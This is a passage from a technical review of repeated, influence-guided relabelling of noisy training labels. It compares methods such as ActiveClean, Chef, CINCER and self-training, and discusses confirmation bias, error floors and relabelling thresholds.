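On real data, one pass leaves many errors. In the noisiest set of human labels for CIFAR-10, about 40% of the labels are wrong. The audit by Li and colleagues found 72% of these with one of its models, and 97% of the labels it flagged were in fact wrong. Removing the flagged images would leave about 16% of the remaining labels wrong. But the remaining errors are harder to find. On CIFAR-100, the audit found 54% of the wrong labels that named an unrelated class and only 28% of those that named a similar one. A large network retrained on the remaining data will also learn the remaining errors,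 so it won't necessarily detect them better than the first model did.

### Half-cleaned data

Repeated cleaning was common practice well before influence functions were applied to deep learning. In *ActiveClean*, Krishnan, Wang and colleagues (2016) call the cycle of training, inspecting, cleaning and retraining the "de facto standard". They also warn that a partly cleaned dataset can produce a worse model than an uncleaned one.

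For example, suppose the true labels for inputs 1, 2, 3 and 4 are 1, 2, 3 and 4, but a faulty instrument recorded each one 6 too high. A line fitted to the recorded labels, this time with an intercept, has the correct slope of 1 but is 6 too high. If someone corrects only the last two labels, the data become 7, 8, 3 and 4, and the slope becomes −1.4. The average error has fallen, but the model now ranks the four inputs in reverse order. Systematic noise makes this likely because the corrected and uncorrected labels follow different rules, and every round except the last leaves a mixture of the two.

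ActiveClean avoids it by never retraining on the mixture. It starts from the model trained on the dirty data. In each round a person cleans a small batch, 50 records by default, and the software moves the parameters one step along

(share already clean) × (gradient on clean records) + (share still dirty) × (gradient on the new batch, after cleaning).

ActiveClean uses each new batch to represent all the uncleaned records. To avoid bias, every uncleaned record must have some chance of being selected, and ActiveClean must weight each selected record by the inverse of that chance. A loop that always selects the most harmful examples gives the others no chance, so ActiveClean's guarantee doesn't cover it.

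The guarantee also gives only limited support for repetition. For models with a single minimum, such as logistic regression, the error shrinks at least as fast as 1/√(bT), where *b* is the batch size and *T* the number of rounds. Since *bT* is the number of records cleaned, ten rounds of 50 and 50 rounds of ten get the same bound, unless the later rounds choose better records. ActiveClean tries to choose better records by learning from each cleaned batch what kinds of error occur and how much fixing them changes the gradient.

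Krishnan and colleagues used ActiveClean on about 250,000 records of corporate donations to doctors, to predict which donations broke the rules. The detection rate was 66% with the dirty data and 97% with all of it cleaned. ActiveClean reached 80% after cleaning less than 1.6% of the records. This is good evidence for choosing records carefully, but it doesn't show how much of the gain came from repeating the process rather than from the choice of records. Also, most of the errors were inconsistent company and drug names rather than wrong labels.

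### How Chef makes rounds affordable

Wu and colleagues designed Chef for training sets whose labels are mostly rough probabilities produced by software, such as 70% "positive". An uncleaned example gets a reduced weight γ in training, usually 0.8, and a cleaned one gets full weight. To score each possible new label for an uncleaned example *z*, Chef adjusts the earlier label-change formula for these weights. If z′ is the example with the new label, the score is

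I(z′, V) − γ I(z, V),

where *V* is the whole trusted set. The most negative score promises the largest drop in trusted loss. One calculation therefore chooses both the examples to clean and the labels to suggest.

Scoring every example for every class in every round is slow. Chef shortens the work as follows:

1. Before the first round, compute and store each example's gradient for every class, along with a measure of its curvature.
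2. In each later round, combine the stored gradients with the current model's inverse-Hessian-vector product to get rough scores.
3. Bound the error in each rough score, using the distance that the parameters have moved since the start.
4. Keep the *b* best examples, and any other whose best possible score would beat the worst possible score among those *b*.
5. Compute exact scores for these candidates only.

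The bounds are approximate because they use the curvature at the starting parameters, but in the experiments this shortcut always selected the same examples as the full calculation. It was 54.7 times as fast on the largest dataset, where it cut the time per round from 151 seconds to 2.8, and 2.3 times as fast on the smallest.

A second shortcut replaces retraining by replaying the parameters and gradients saved at every step of the previous training run. At each step, the software calculates the contribution of the relabelled examples exactly and adjusts the stored gradient for the other examples using a quickly computed estimate of the curvature. It occasionally computes the full gradient to stop errors from building up. This was up to 7.5 times as fast as retraining.

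Both shortcuts need a strongly convex loss, which in practice limits them to models like logistic regression on fixed features. Retraining such models already takes little compute.

### The same labels in one batch or ten

Wu and colleagues cleaned 100 labels in each of six two-class datasets, either all at once or in ten batches of ten. The first three datasets contain medical images, and the other three contain photographs classed as fashionable or not, statements about public figures, and tweets about airlines. The results below use Chef's own suggested labels. F1 here measures the quality of the model's predictions.

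| Dataset | Training examples | Trusted examples | F1 before cleaning | One batch of 100 | Ten batches of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC | 78,487 | 579 | 0.6284 | 0.6293 | 0.6293 |
| Retina | 31,615 | 3,512 | 0.5565 | 0.5582 | 0.5582 |
| CheXpert | 37,882 | 234 | 0.5244 | 0.5297 | 0.5300 |
| Fashion | 29,031 | 146 | 0.5140 | 0.5177 | 0.5181 |
| Fact | 38,176 | 255 | 0.6595 | 0.6609 | 0.6609 |
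| Twitter | 11,606 | 37 | 0.6485 | 0.6680 | 0.6697 |

Cleaning helped every time, though rarely by much. Splitting the cleaning into ten rounds raised the score by 0.0017 on Twitter and by at most 0.0004 elsewhere. The Twitter scores varied by about 0.005 between runs, so even the 0.0017 gain could be chance. On Twitter, ten rounds did slightly worse than one when the labels came from human annotators. The incremental update scored 0.6597 there, lower than cleaning everything in one batch with ordinary retraining.

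This comparison holds the number of labels fixed, but 100 labels are less than 1% of even the smallest training set. The three medical datasets were an extreme case because their uncleaned labels were random. In another test, Wu and colleagues trained only on the cleaned examples, and F1 on MIMIC reached 0.90. Those hundred examples produced a far better model alone than when mixed with 78,000 random labels.

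Repetition helped more when Wu and colleagues rounded the rough probabilities to definite labels, which is closer to the problem of corrupt labels. With Chef's suggestions, the MIMIC score fell from 0.641 to 0.638 with one batch but rose to 0.697 with ten. Ten batches also beat one by about 0.02 on CheXpert and Retina. The Fashion results, including the error bars, are identical for both batch sizes, so they may come from a single set of runs. Ten rounds also helped methods that don't use influence. On MIMIC, an active-learning method that picks the examples the model is least sure about gained 0.025 from smaller batches, nearly the same as the 0.026 that Chef's selection gained with human labels. So part of the benefit seems to come from updating the model between choices, however the choices are made.

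The most informative test used a budget of 1,000 labels and varied the batch size from 1,000 down to ten.

| Rounds | Labels per round | Twitter F1 | Fashion F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.6509 | 0.6605 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.8672 | 0.6942 |
| 2 | 500 | 0.8932 | 0.6993 |
| 5 | 200 | 0.8939 | 0.6990 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.9149 | 0.7042 |
| 20 | 50 | 0.9105 | 0.7065 |
| 50 | 20 | 0.9046 | 0.7089 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.9064 | 0.7082 |

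A single batch achieved 82% of the best improvement on Twitter and 70% on Fashion. Ten rounds achieved most of the remaining improvement, so Wu and colleagues recommend batches of about a tenth of the budget. The pattern is plausible and fits the argument about interactions, since far more interactions are possible in a batch of 1,000 than in a batch of 100.

The test sets are too small to give much confidence in these gains, though. The Twitter test set has 37 tweets, so the gain from one round to ten is about two tweets. Fashion's best gain over one batch is about two of its 146 test images. The results have no error bars. Fashion also starts at 0.66 here but at 0.51 in the main experiment, although the paper describes the other settings as unchanged.

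### Why the software's labels beat the annotators' labels

Chef's suggestions usually produced better models than human labels did, and Wu and colleagues take this as a sign that the suggestions may be more accurate. By their own counts, though, the suggestions seem to have been less accurate on the medical images. Of 100 suggested labels, 95 matched the reference labels on MIMIC, 89 on Retina and 79 on CheXpert. The simulated annotators for these datasets were each wrong 5% of the time, so a majority vote of three is wrong only 0.7% of the time. On CheXpert, the suggestions still gave a slightly better model than these more accurate labels.

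Wu and colleagues point out that CheXpert's reference labels came from an automatic tool and contain errors. Those errors could account for some of the 21 mismatches. A simpler explanation is that Chef chooses each label for its effect on the trusted set. An honest annotator has to give the correct label even when it is harmful, but the software can choose whichever label helps. We would expect this to lower the trusted loss even if the software had no information about the true labels. Some of the benefit carried over to the test data because it came from similar sources.

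The crowdsourced datasets had no reference labels for their training examples, so Wu and colleagues plotted the single most influential example in each of Twitter and Fashion. Each lay close to checked examples that had the label Chef suggested for it. But Chef suggested that label largely because the example was close to checked examples. The human labels were also at a disadvantage on Twitter and Fact, because an example kept its old rough label if the annotators' majority answer was "neutral" or "ambiguous", while Chef's suggestion always replaced the old label.

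Training a different kind of model on each version of the dataset would better test whether the suggested labels are more accurate, because more accurate labels should help that model too. Until someone does this, the higher scores are evidence that Chef's labels suit the model and trusted set they were chosen for.

### Going back to labels already accepted

Teso and colleagues built their system, CINCER, around a different argument for repetition. A system that checks only incoming labels never rechecks the errors it misses, so they stay in the training set and make the model more likely to accept similar errors later. CINCER therefore shows a person a suspicious new example together with the training example that made it suspicious.

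In the experiments, the model started with 100 or 500 examples and received new ones one at a time, with 20% of the labels in both groups corrupted at random. The model was retrained from scratch after each arrival. A new example counted as suspicious if the model gave its own predicted label a probability at least 0.2 higher than the given label's. CINCER cleaned between 33% and 80% more examples than two alternatives. It found about 75% of the wrong labels, against 50% for the others, and only about 5% of its questions involved no wrong label.

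The number of questions was similar for every method, between 21 and 58 depending on the dataset. But each CINCER question covers two examples, while the simplest alternative covers one, so a person using CINCER checks up to twice as many labels. That could explain much of the difference. The experiment is good evidence for going back to old labels, but it doesn't measure what the retraining adds, because all the methods retrained equally often.

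The other alternative drops the older example whenever the person confirms the new one. CINCER consistently gave a higher F1, and Teso and colleagues conclude that relabelling provides information that dropping loses. That is probably right, but CINCER also has a person check the older example, whereas the alternative deletes it unchecked, even if its label was correct. A fair comparison of relabelling with dropping would delete only the examples that the person had found to be mislabelled.

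Teso and colleagues suggest dealing with systematic noise through several rounds of cleaning, with influence scores for whole groups of examples. When noise is systematic, the older example is likely to belong to a group with the same error. If only that example is corrected, the others can still lead the model to wrongly flag another new example.

### Repeating until nothing harmful is left

In *INFFEED*, Banerjee, Sarkar and colleagues (2024) tried influence-based relabelling on posts about hate speech, political stance, irony and sarcasm. Their main experiment used only one round. They trained a model on part of the data, found the training examples that most influenced its output on each remaining post, and relabelled the post by a vote among those examples' labels. This changed about 5% of the labels. The resulting models usually scored 2 to 2.5 points higher than models fine-tuned without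 the changes.

A second experiment does repeat the process. A model trained on human-labelled posts labels a new set of posts, and a second model trains on those automatic labels. People then recheck the posts that most harm the second model's predictions on the trusted set, and the model is retrained. This cycle continues until no harmful posts turn up.

People had to change only 7 to 21 labels per dataset. On one hate-speech dataset, 17 changes raised accuracy from 61% to 65%, compared with 67% when people had labelled every new post. The changes closed two thirds of the accuracy gap with full human labelling on two of the six datasets. On the other four they closed a third of it or less, and accuracy on the sarcasm data didn't improve at all. Banerjee and colleagues describe the results as very close to full human labelling, which is reasonable only for the first two datasets.

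A gain of four percentage points on 500 test posts is 20 posts, which is a lot to gain from changing 17 labels. Two fine-tuning runs of the same language model can easily differ by that much, and the paper doesn't report the variation between runs for this experiment. It also doesn't give results from the end of the first round, so we can't tell whether the later rounds made a difference. The meaning of the scores' sign is also unclear, because the paper describes examples with negative scores as helpful in one place but sends them for rechecking in another.

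### Recent multi-round methods

Several papers from 2025 and 2026 repeat the relabelling step, but none of them uses influence scores to choose the examples. In *Noise-Aware Framework for Correcting Corrupted Labels* (2026), each round blends the model's prediction with the label from the previous round:

new label = α × prediction + (1 − α) × previous label.

Changing labels in small steps avoids abrupt changes, but the changes accumulate over rounds. With α = 0.2, the original label keeps 80% of its weight after one round, 33% after five and 11% after ten. The rest comes from the model's own predictions. *Self Iterative Label Refinement via Robust Unlabeled Learning* (2025) goes further and replaces every label with the current classifier's prediction in each round. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) refines the labels on individual steps of a model's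 reasoning and keeps most of the original labels.

This kind of repetition has some theoretical support. *Self-Boost via Optimal Retraining* (2025) derives the best way to combine given labels with a model's predictions, for simple models and very large datasets, and analyses the effect of repeating this over several rounds. Its method beat earlier forms of retraining when many labels were wrong.

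*Robust Self-Training with Closed-loop Label Correction for Learning from Noisy Labels* (2026) is closer to the procedure described here, because it uses a small clean set to guide the corrections in every round. On the CIFAR photographs, the correction steps took only about 1% of the total training time. When a method can rewrite any label in any round, later rounds usually bring more changes, so comparing round one with round five does not separate the effect of repeating the process from the effect of changing more labels.

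When people do the relabelling, repetition can also catch their mistakes. *Deep Active Re-Labeling* (2026) allows repeated checks of the same example. If an annotator is wrong 10% of the time and each answer is independent, the chance of three wrong answers in a row is 0.1%. The paper treats asking one expert several times as equivalent to asking several annotators. This seems reasonable for slips of attention, but an expert who misunderstands a category will give the same wrong answer each time.

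### What else the computing time could buy

For a deep network, retraining is usually the slowest part of a round. Li and colleagues audited 5,000 images in about a hundredth of the time needed to train the model. Computing influence scores can take longer than retraining, as in Kong and colleagues' experiments, where scoring took hours.

Li and colleagues also timed a simple alternative, confident learning, which is the method behind Cleanlab. It needed four short extra training runs totalling about 23 minutes, roughly as long as training their smaller model once. Removing the examples it flagged gave an average accuracy of 90.3%, compared with 90.2% for removing those the audit flagged. A developer with time for one more training run could therefore use it for a second round, or to check the original labels against predictions from models that never trained on them. Nobody seems to have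 compared these two options for influence-guided cleaning using equal amounts of compute.

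## Can repeated rounds reinforce the model's own mistakes?

Repeated rounds can reinforce the model's mistakes because the model that judges the labels was trained on them. A model that has learned a wrong label tends to give similar inputs the same wrong label. If that model also chooses the replacement labels, it can spread the error to more examples, and the next model then learns from them. Arazo, Ortego and colleagues (2019) call this confirmation bias in *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning*. In their account, training a model on incorrect predictions makes it more confident in them and harder to correct.

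Suppose a model can't tell ten photographs of cats apart, and six of them are labelled "dog". After training, the model will give each photograph a probability of about 60% for "dog". If software then replaces every label with the most likely class, the four correct labels become wrong, and the next model will give each photograph a probability of nearly 100% for "dog". If only four labels had been wrong, the same rule would have corrected them all. In both cases the majority label spreads to the whole group, so the training set no longer contains conflicting labels that could reveal an error in later rounds.

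An influence-guided loop has some protection if the trusted set contains a similar cat, because the model will misclassify that cat and the influence scores should help identify the six wrong labels. Otherwise the "dog" label can spread in the same way. Over several rounds, many small changes like this make the labels drift, and "dog" may come to include a certain kind of cat.

Li and colleagues measured how quickly a model fits wrong labels, using a sample of human-labelled CIFAR-10 images in which 39.4% of the labels were wrong. After two passes over the training data, the model's predictions differed from 39.5% of the labels. After 40 passes, they differed from 0.6%. Training also made mislabelled images look less like their true class in the final features of the network that would be used to check their labels. When the labelled class was excluded, the class a mislabelled image most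 resembled in those features was its true class in at most 8% of cases, which is worse than guessing on CIFAR-10.

### Why consistent errors are the hard case

A model's predictions tend to correct random errors because most similar examples usually still have the right label. Consistent errors, however, can form the majority themselves. Zhang and colleagues give an invented example from the world of Harry Potter, in which a ministry should hire graduates on education alone but has turned down well-educated applicants from non-magical families. A model trained on the hiring records learns this bias. If it then relabels the records, it will change few labels in the affected group, and the ones it changes may be the fair decisions. In their example, two trusted cases are enough to identify the biased records as suspect, although they would be far too few to train a good model.

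Influence scores are also worse at finding errors when the errors are consistent. Li and colleagues tested TracIn's self-influence on CIFAR-100 without a trusted set, measuring how often a wrong label ranked as more suspect than a right one. This happened 92% of the time with 60% random noise, but only 71% of the time when 40% of the labels had been changed to a similar class.

Labels produced by another model can have the same problem. In *Joint Optimization Framework for Learning with Noisy Labels*, Tanaka, Ikami and colleagues (2018) labelled CIFAR-10 images by grouping them according to features from a pretrained network, which left 37.5% of the labels wrong. A new network still reached a lower training loss on these labels than on a set with about 27% random errors. The researchers' relabelling method worked well on random errors but did not adequately update these labels. They explain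 that the labels already suited a neural network, so changing them would do little to lower the loss.

### A simple model of repeated relabelling

A short calculation shows how a loop can improve a bad dataset and damage a good one. Let *e* be the share of labels that are wrong. In each round the loop flags a share *r* of the wrong labels (its recall) and gives a share *q* of those the true label. It also changes a share *f* of the right labels to wrong ones. (An earlier section used *r* for what is *q* here.) The share of wrong labels after the round is

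e(1 − rq) + (1 − e)f.

The first term counts the wrong labels that remain wrong, and the second counts the newly spoiled ones. The share stops changing when the loop spoils as many labels as it corrects, so that e·rq = (1 − e)f. This gives a floor of

f/(f + rq).

If *r* = 0.6, *q* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.02, values chosen only for illustration, the floor is 3.6%. Repeated rounds move a dataset towards this floor, so one that starts with a larger share of corrupt examples improves and a cleaner one gets worse.

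| Round | Starts with 20% wrong | Starts with 1% wrong | Starts with 20% wrong, and the loop never catches its own errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.0% | 1.0% | 20.0% |
| 1 | 10.8% | 2.4% | 10.8% |
| 2 | 6.8% | 3.1% | 8.3% |
| 3 | 5.0% | 3.4% | 8.4% |
| 4 | 4.2% | 3.5% | 9.5% |

The detector's flags become less accurate as the data get cleaner. When 20% of the labels are wrong, 88% of the flagged labels are wrong. When 5% are wrong, the figure drops to 61%, even though the detector is equally good in both cases. At 1% it is 23%, because nearly all the labels that the loop could flag are right.

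The formula assumes that every wrong label is equally easy to catch, which is optimistic in two ways. First, the errors that remain after a round or two tend to be harder to find, as the previous section described. If *r* falls to 0.2 once the easy errors are gone, the floor rises to 10%. A dataset that had reached 5.0% would then rise again to 6.0% and 6.8% over the next two rounds.

Second, the model's predictions may match the errors that the loop has introduced. The last column of the table shows the extreme case, where later rounds never catch these errors. The dataset is at its best after two rounds and then gets steadily worse. In practice *f* would probably fall over time as the loop ran out of doubtful labels to spoil, so the decline should be slower than in the table. Still, a developer who sees two good rounds can't assume that a third will help.

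### What happens when models label their own data

Most of the experimental evidence comes from self-labelling, in which the model's own predictions replace many of the labels. An influence-guided loop usually changes fewer labels and chooses them by their effect on checked examples. We expect this to weaken the feedback, but nobody seems to have measured by how much, so the results below apply to such loops only by analogy.

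Arazo and colleagues kept the true labels of either 500 or 4,000 CIFAR-10 images and removed the rest. They trained a network on the labelled images for ten passes, then used its own predictions as labels for the other images, updating these labels after every pass. The table shows the error on separate validation images, with and without two remedies. One remedy puts at least 16 truly labelled images in every training batch of 100. The other, mixup, trains the network on pairs of images blended together, with their labels blended in the same proportions, which discourages extreme confidence.

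| Training method | 500 true labels | 4,000 true labels |
|---|---|---|
| Plain self-labelling | 52.4% | 11.4% |
| At least 16 true labels per batch | 35.1% | 10.9% |
| Mixup | 32.1% | 7.2% |
| Both | 13.7% | 6.9% |

In a slightly different set-up, training on the labelled images alone gave test errors of 43.6% and 19.3%. Plain self-labelling therefore seems to have reduced the error with 4,000 true labels but increased it with 500. The network's confidence in its incorrect predictions also rose greatly during training. *Active Self-Semi-Supervised Learning for Few Labeled Samples* (2022) likewise reports that confirmation bias is worse with fewer true labels, and suggests that most of the damage may occur early in training.

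How well the remedies worked depended on the network. With 500 true labels, a different design still had an error of 29.5% after both remedies, because it fitted the incorrect labels without properly learning the true ones. Varying the images' colours and randomly switching off parts of the network during training reduced the error to 10.9%. Requiring more true labels per batch didn't always help. Raising the minimum from 16 to 64 increased the first network's error from 13.7% to 19.4%.

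A developer can copy the idea of keeping true labels in every batch, but those labels can't come from the trusted set, which has to stay out of training. The loop would need a second set of checked examples, which could be those whose labels people confirmed in earlier rounds.

Tanaka and colleagues' method is closer to label repair, because all the images start with labels and some of those are wrong. It works as follows:

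1. Train on the given labels with a high learning rate, which keeps the network from fitting the wrong ones.
2. After 70 passes, start replacing every label with the network's predicted probabilities, averaged over the last ten passes. Repeat after each pass.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the final labels.

When about 63% of the CIFAR-10 labels were randomly wrong, the method reduced the share of wrong labels to 13.6%. Test accuracy at the end of training was 86.0%, compared with 36.6% for ordinary training on the uncorrected labels. On a million clothing photographs from shopping websites, where sellers' descriptions often confused classes such as knitwear and sweaters, accuracy rose from 66.8% to 72.2%. Repeated relabelling can therefore help with realistic errors too, even without a trusted set.

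But accuracy depends on when relabelling starts. With the same 63% of labels wrong, validation accuracy was 38.0% when relabelling started on the first pass, against 86.1% when it started after 100 passes. Starting on the first pass replaced useful labels with the predictions of an untrained network, which are close to arbitrary.

There are also signs of drift when relabelling goes on too long. In a test where 40% of the labels in some classes had been changed to a similar class, accuracy was 91.8% when relabelling stopped after 100 passes and fell gradually to 90.7% when it continued for 300. There was no such decline with random errors. The difference is small and may partly be chance, but we would expect this pattern if consistent errors cause more feedback.

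A loop that can change any label can also reach zero training loss by giving every example the same label and training a useless model that always predicts it. Tanaka and colleagues prevent this by penalising the network when its average predictions differ from the expected share of each class, and Arazo and colleagues use the same penalty. The penalty requires a reasonable estimate of those shares, and it does not address errors that leave them unchanged, such as when equal numbers of cats and dogs have swapped labels.

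The same problem affects stopping rules. In *Self Iterative Label Refinement via Robust Unlabeled Learning*, a classifier relabels the entire dataset in each round, ideally until every label is right. But the labels will also stop changing if the classifier has learned a wrong pattern and reproduces it exactly, so a round with no changes shows only that the classifier's predictions match the labels, which may still be wrong.

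### Why the best number of rounds may be small

*Why Self-Training Helps and Hurts* (Wu, Yang and Sun, 2026) derives how the error changes over repeated self-training in linear regression. The first model trains on noisy labels. In each later round, a new model trains on fresh inputs, with the previous model's predictions as labels. The analysis assumes each model has more parameters than training examples, so the examples in one round can't pass on everything the previous model has learned.

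Each round therefore loses some information. This removes noise from the original labels, which helps, but also part of the real pattern, which hurts. The noise fades faster than a strong pattern because it is spread over all parameter directions, while a strong pattern lies in a few directions that most samples reveal.

Suppose, in their formulas, that there are twice as many parameters as examples, the noise has a variance of 4, and the inputs vary 25 times as much along the direction that carries the pattern as along the others. A model that always predicted zero would have an error of 25.

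| Round of self-training | Error from noise | Error from losing the pattern | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.04 | 0.04 | 4.07 |
| 1 | 2.05 | 0.14 | 2.19 |
| 2 | 1.06 | 0.31 | 1.37 |
| 3 | 0.56 | 0.53 | 1.09 |
| 4 | 0.31 | 0.79 | 1.10 |
| 10 | 0.04 | 3.07 | 3.11 |

Three rounds are best here, although ten are still better than none. The best number of rounds would be higher with a stronger pattern. Wu, Yang and Sun also propose a way to estimate the best stopping point from the training data.

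The calculation leaves out parts of a repair loop, including the original labels, a trusted set and people. It also assumes that the original noise is random. If a consistent labelling error followed a strong feature of the inputs, the model would learn it as part of the pattern, and self-training would preserve it while removing the random noise around it.

### Judging a label with a model that never trained on it

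A model that has memorised a wrong label can't provide independent evidence about it. Out-of-fold prediction avoids this by splitting the training set into, say, four parts and judging the labels in each part with a model trained on the other three.

Li and colleagues tested this with confident learning. On average, the number of labels it flagged was 93% of the number that were actually wrong. But the flags were less accurate when labels had been moved to a similar class, with only 77% of the flagged labels wrong on CIFAR-10 and 56% on CIFAR-100. At 56%, relabelling every flagged example reduces the number of wrong labels only if at least 79% of the wrong ones among them get their true label. The models never saw the labels they judged, but they had learned the same kind of error from the other three parts of the data.

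Relabelling can also damage clean data. On CIFAR-100 with its original labels, confident learning flagged 4.6% of the examples. If a loop changed every flagged label, *f* would be 0.046, and with the earlier values of *r* and *q* the floor would rise from 3.6% to 7.8%.

When errors come from particular annotators or websites, it might help to split the data by source instead of at random. Then no model would check an annotator's labels after being trained on that annotator's other labels. This wouldn't help if all the annotators made the same mistake.

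Training two models is an older approach. In co-teaching, described earlier, neither network trains only on its own choices. The later DivideMix also has two networks sort the data for each other, and it treats suspect examples as unlabelled. *SG-OIF* (2025) describes a method that combines the two ideas in this section by using out-of-fold predictions to find a subset of probably clean examples, then applying co-teaching to that subset. The method does particularly well on random errors but needs several extra training runs. Two networks that learn from the same labels can still learn the same consistent error, and then their agreement is weak evidence that a label is correct.

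Deng and colleagues come closest to testing this remedy in an influence-guided loop. Their method, MisDetect, judges suspect examples using a model trained only on its pool of probably clean examples. It also removes examples instead of relabelling them, so it can't add new wrong labels to the training set. Its F1 was 14% higher on average than Cleanlab's, although influence probably accounted for only a small part of the difference.

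The clean pool is a possible weak point because nothing removes an example once it enters. An example enters if its loss is more than one standard deviation below the average. A wrong label that belongs to a consistent pattern could have a low loss from the start, and it would then stay in the pool and affect the judgement of every later suspect.

### Going back to the original labels

A loop that edits its own previous edits can count the same evidence more than once. Suppose annotators are right 80% of the time, so the odds that a given label is correct are 4 to 1, and a model's prediction favours the other class by 9 to 1. If the two sources are independent and the classes are equally common, the combined odds are 9 to 4 for the new class, or a probability of 69%. Now suppose the loop stores this probability as the label and the next model makes the same prediction. Combining the two gives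 odds of 81 to 4, or 95%, without any new evidence. If the loop had combined the new prediction with the original label instead, the probability would still be 69%.

*Self-Boost via Optimal Retraining* gives this approach some theoretical support. The best rule it derives for two classes combines the model's latest prediction with the *original* label in every round, weighting the label by how often annotators are wrong. By contrast, the gradual blending in *Noise-Aware Framework for Correcting Corrupted Labels* starts from the previous round's label, so the original label's weight shrinks each round.

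Some feedback remains even when the original labels are kept. Every round reuses the same training examples, so the model's predictions depend on labels it has already seen. The theory handles this with correction terms that make the process behave as if each round had fresh data. The results cover simple models and labels flipped at random. If the errors are consistent, the prediction and the original label can share the same mistake, and the rule would treat them as independent evidence.

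The same paper describes a more cautious method from earlier work, which trains only on examples where the prediction and the given label agree. This method can discard labels but never writes new ones. But among the ten cats, it would keep the six wrong labels and discard the four right ones.

*Robust Self-Training with Closed-loop Label Correction for Learning from Noisy Labels* keeps the original label and the suggested correction from every round. The new label is a weighted average of them all, and the method chooses the weights that best fit part of a small clean set. It can give a poor latest correction zero weight, so the previous average is always available. This is the basis for the paper's proof that the expected loss of the labels never rises from one round to the next.

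The proof assumes that the method finds the best weights, but in practice it estimates them from a limited number of clean examples. The method also uses one set of weights for all the labels, so the average can improve while labels for a small group get worse. The guarantee covers the labels rather than the model trained on them. Even so, the method is a much better safeguard than overwriting the labels. The main experiments used 5,000 clean images alongside 45,000 noisy ones, and checking 5,000 images is a lot of work for most projects.

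Discarding the original labels may help when most of them are wrong. Tanaka and colleagues argue that an earlier method performed poorly at high noise because it used the original labels until the end, and their own method replaces them completely. A developer can still store the original labels and test, on checked examples, whether including them helps.

### Keeping a record of doubt

If software replaces a label with the single most likely class, a 51% guess counts the same as a certain answer in the next round. Soft labels preserve the difference by keeping the probability of each class. In Tanaka and colleagues' comparison, they raised test accuracy only slightly, from 85.7% to 86.0%, but the probabilities helped indicate which labels were right. In another test, 99.8% of the labels with a probability above 0.99 were right, compared with 73.1% of those below 0.9. The labels below 0.9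 made up 13% of the total and contained about 70% of the remaining errors, so a person could start by checking those.

The probabilities are less useful once confirmation bias has made the model confident in its mistakes. Tanaka and colleagues' method also needs an extra loss term that pushes each soft label towards a single class, because otherwise the labels come to match the network's predictions and neither improves further.

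An independent relabeller, either a person or a model that learned from different data, can help where the model is confidently wrong. Independence is hard to guarantee, as the labels from the pretrained network showed. People can share mistakes too, and *Deep Active Re-Labeling* acknowledges that annotation errors depend on the annotator's biases and the difficulty of the example. It would be sensible to hide the current label and the model's suggestion from the person, so that neither influences the answer. People should also check some examples that the loop has not flagged, because these will include the errors that the model agrees with. Teso and colleagues warn that such errors can lead the model to accept similar ones later.

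Finally, a developer can log every change, with the old label, the new label, the round, the score and who or what made the decision. No study seems to have tested how much this helps, but it takes very little work and several of the other remedies depend on it. The developer can use the log to restore the original labels, undo a bad round or spot drift. If most of the changes in round five turn "cat" into "dog", the loop is either correcting a consistent error or creating one, and a person can check a sample to find out which.

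A developer can also use the log to estimate *rq* and *f* in the simple model above. They could include a few hundred training examples whose true labels are known and deliberately mislabel some of them. The log would then show how many of the planted errors the loop corrected in each round and how many of the right labels it changed. Once the loop is estimated to spoil as many labels as it corrects, another round of automatic relabelling is likely to do harm. The planted errors should resemble the real ones, because randomly flipped labels would make the loop look better at catching consistent errors than it is.

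## How does the procedure come to change labels that were right?

The procedure treats a mistake on the trusted set as a sign that some training labels are wrong, but models also make mistakes for other reasons. The scoring step will usually flag some examples anyway, because some count as harmful even when every label is right. If the loop changes or removes those examples, it overcorrects. The share of right labels that each round makes wrong also sets the error floor described in the previous section.

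### Mistakes that no label caused

Zhang and colleagues describe three situations in which DUTI, their search for the smallest label repair, flags only correct labels. The model may be too simple for the task, such as a linear model used where the true boundary is curved. The trusted items may lie in a region that the training data barely cover, so the model has to extrapolate. Or the outcomes near the boundary may be nearly random, and an overly flexible model has fitted the noise in its sample. In all three situations, the model gets trusted items wrong even though no training label is wrong.

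When the model is too simple, the procedure can change a correct label to compensate for the model's poor fit. Suppose the true rule is y = x², and we fit y = bx to the correct points (1, 1), (2, 4), (3, 9) and (4, 16). The slope is 3.33, so the model predicts 6.67 for a trusted item at x = 2, where the right answer is 4. The fourth point is the only harmful one, with an influence score of 7.6. Lowering its label from 16 to 6 makes the slope 2 and the trusted prediction exactly right, but the prediction at x = 4 falls from 13.3 to 8, further from the correct value of 16. Because the trusted error is now zero, the procedure has no signal that the change was wrong.

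When outcomes are uncertain, the procedure can change correct labels even if the model is well chosen. Suppose 100 training patients have identical records, 60 of them returned to hospital and 40 did not, and a trusted set has the same proportions. The model gives each patient a 60% chance of returning. This is the best possible prediction, but every trusted patient who did not return still counts as misclassified. Tracing those errors back to the training data marks the 60 returning patients as harmful, though their labels are correct.

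If the loop swaps 20 of their labels, the prediction drops to 40%. The prediction is now wrong for the trusted patients who did return, so the next round swaps 20 labels the other way. If it picks them at random, the prediction goes back to 60%, but about 27 of the 100 labels are wrong.

Chef avoids this by scoring against the whole trusted set, where the opposing influences of the two groups of patients cancel at 60%. A loop that traces only from errors leaves out the trusted items that a model trained on the current labels predicts correctly.

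Zhang and colleagues advise the expert to suspect the model or the coverage of the data if none of the flagged labels turn out to be wrong. This check isn't possible in an automatic loop, because nobody reviews the flagged labels.

### How a loose threshold spoils clean data

Kong and colleagues measured how RDIA's results depend on α, the influence score above which it relabels an example. They trained logistic regression on 11,684 MNIST images of two digits, after flipping a chosen share of the labels. Each cell below gives the test loss, with the number of relabelled examples in brackets.

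| Threshold | No flipped labels | 20% flipped | 50% flipped | 80% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No relabelling | 0.0245 | 0.2567 | 0.6942 | 1.5975 |
| α = 0.01 (strict) | 0.0235 (6) | 0.0443 (1,439) | 0.0903 (3,626) | 0.1009 (6,140) |
| α = 0.002 | 0.0207 (71) | 0.0315 (1,721) | 0.0519 (4,139) | 0.0465 (6,545) |
| α = 0.0002 (loose) | 0.0903 (530) | 0.0392 (1,804) | 0.0410 (4,193) | 0.0405 (6,589) |

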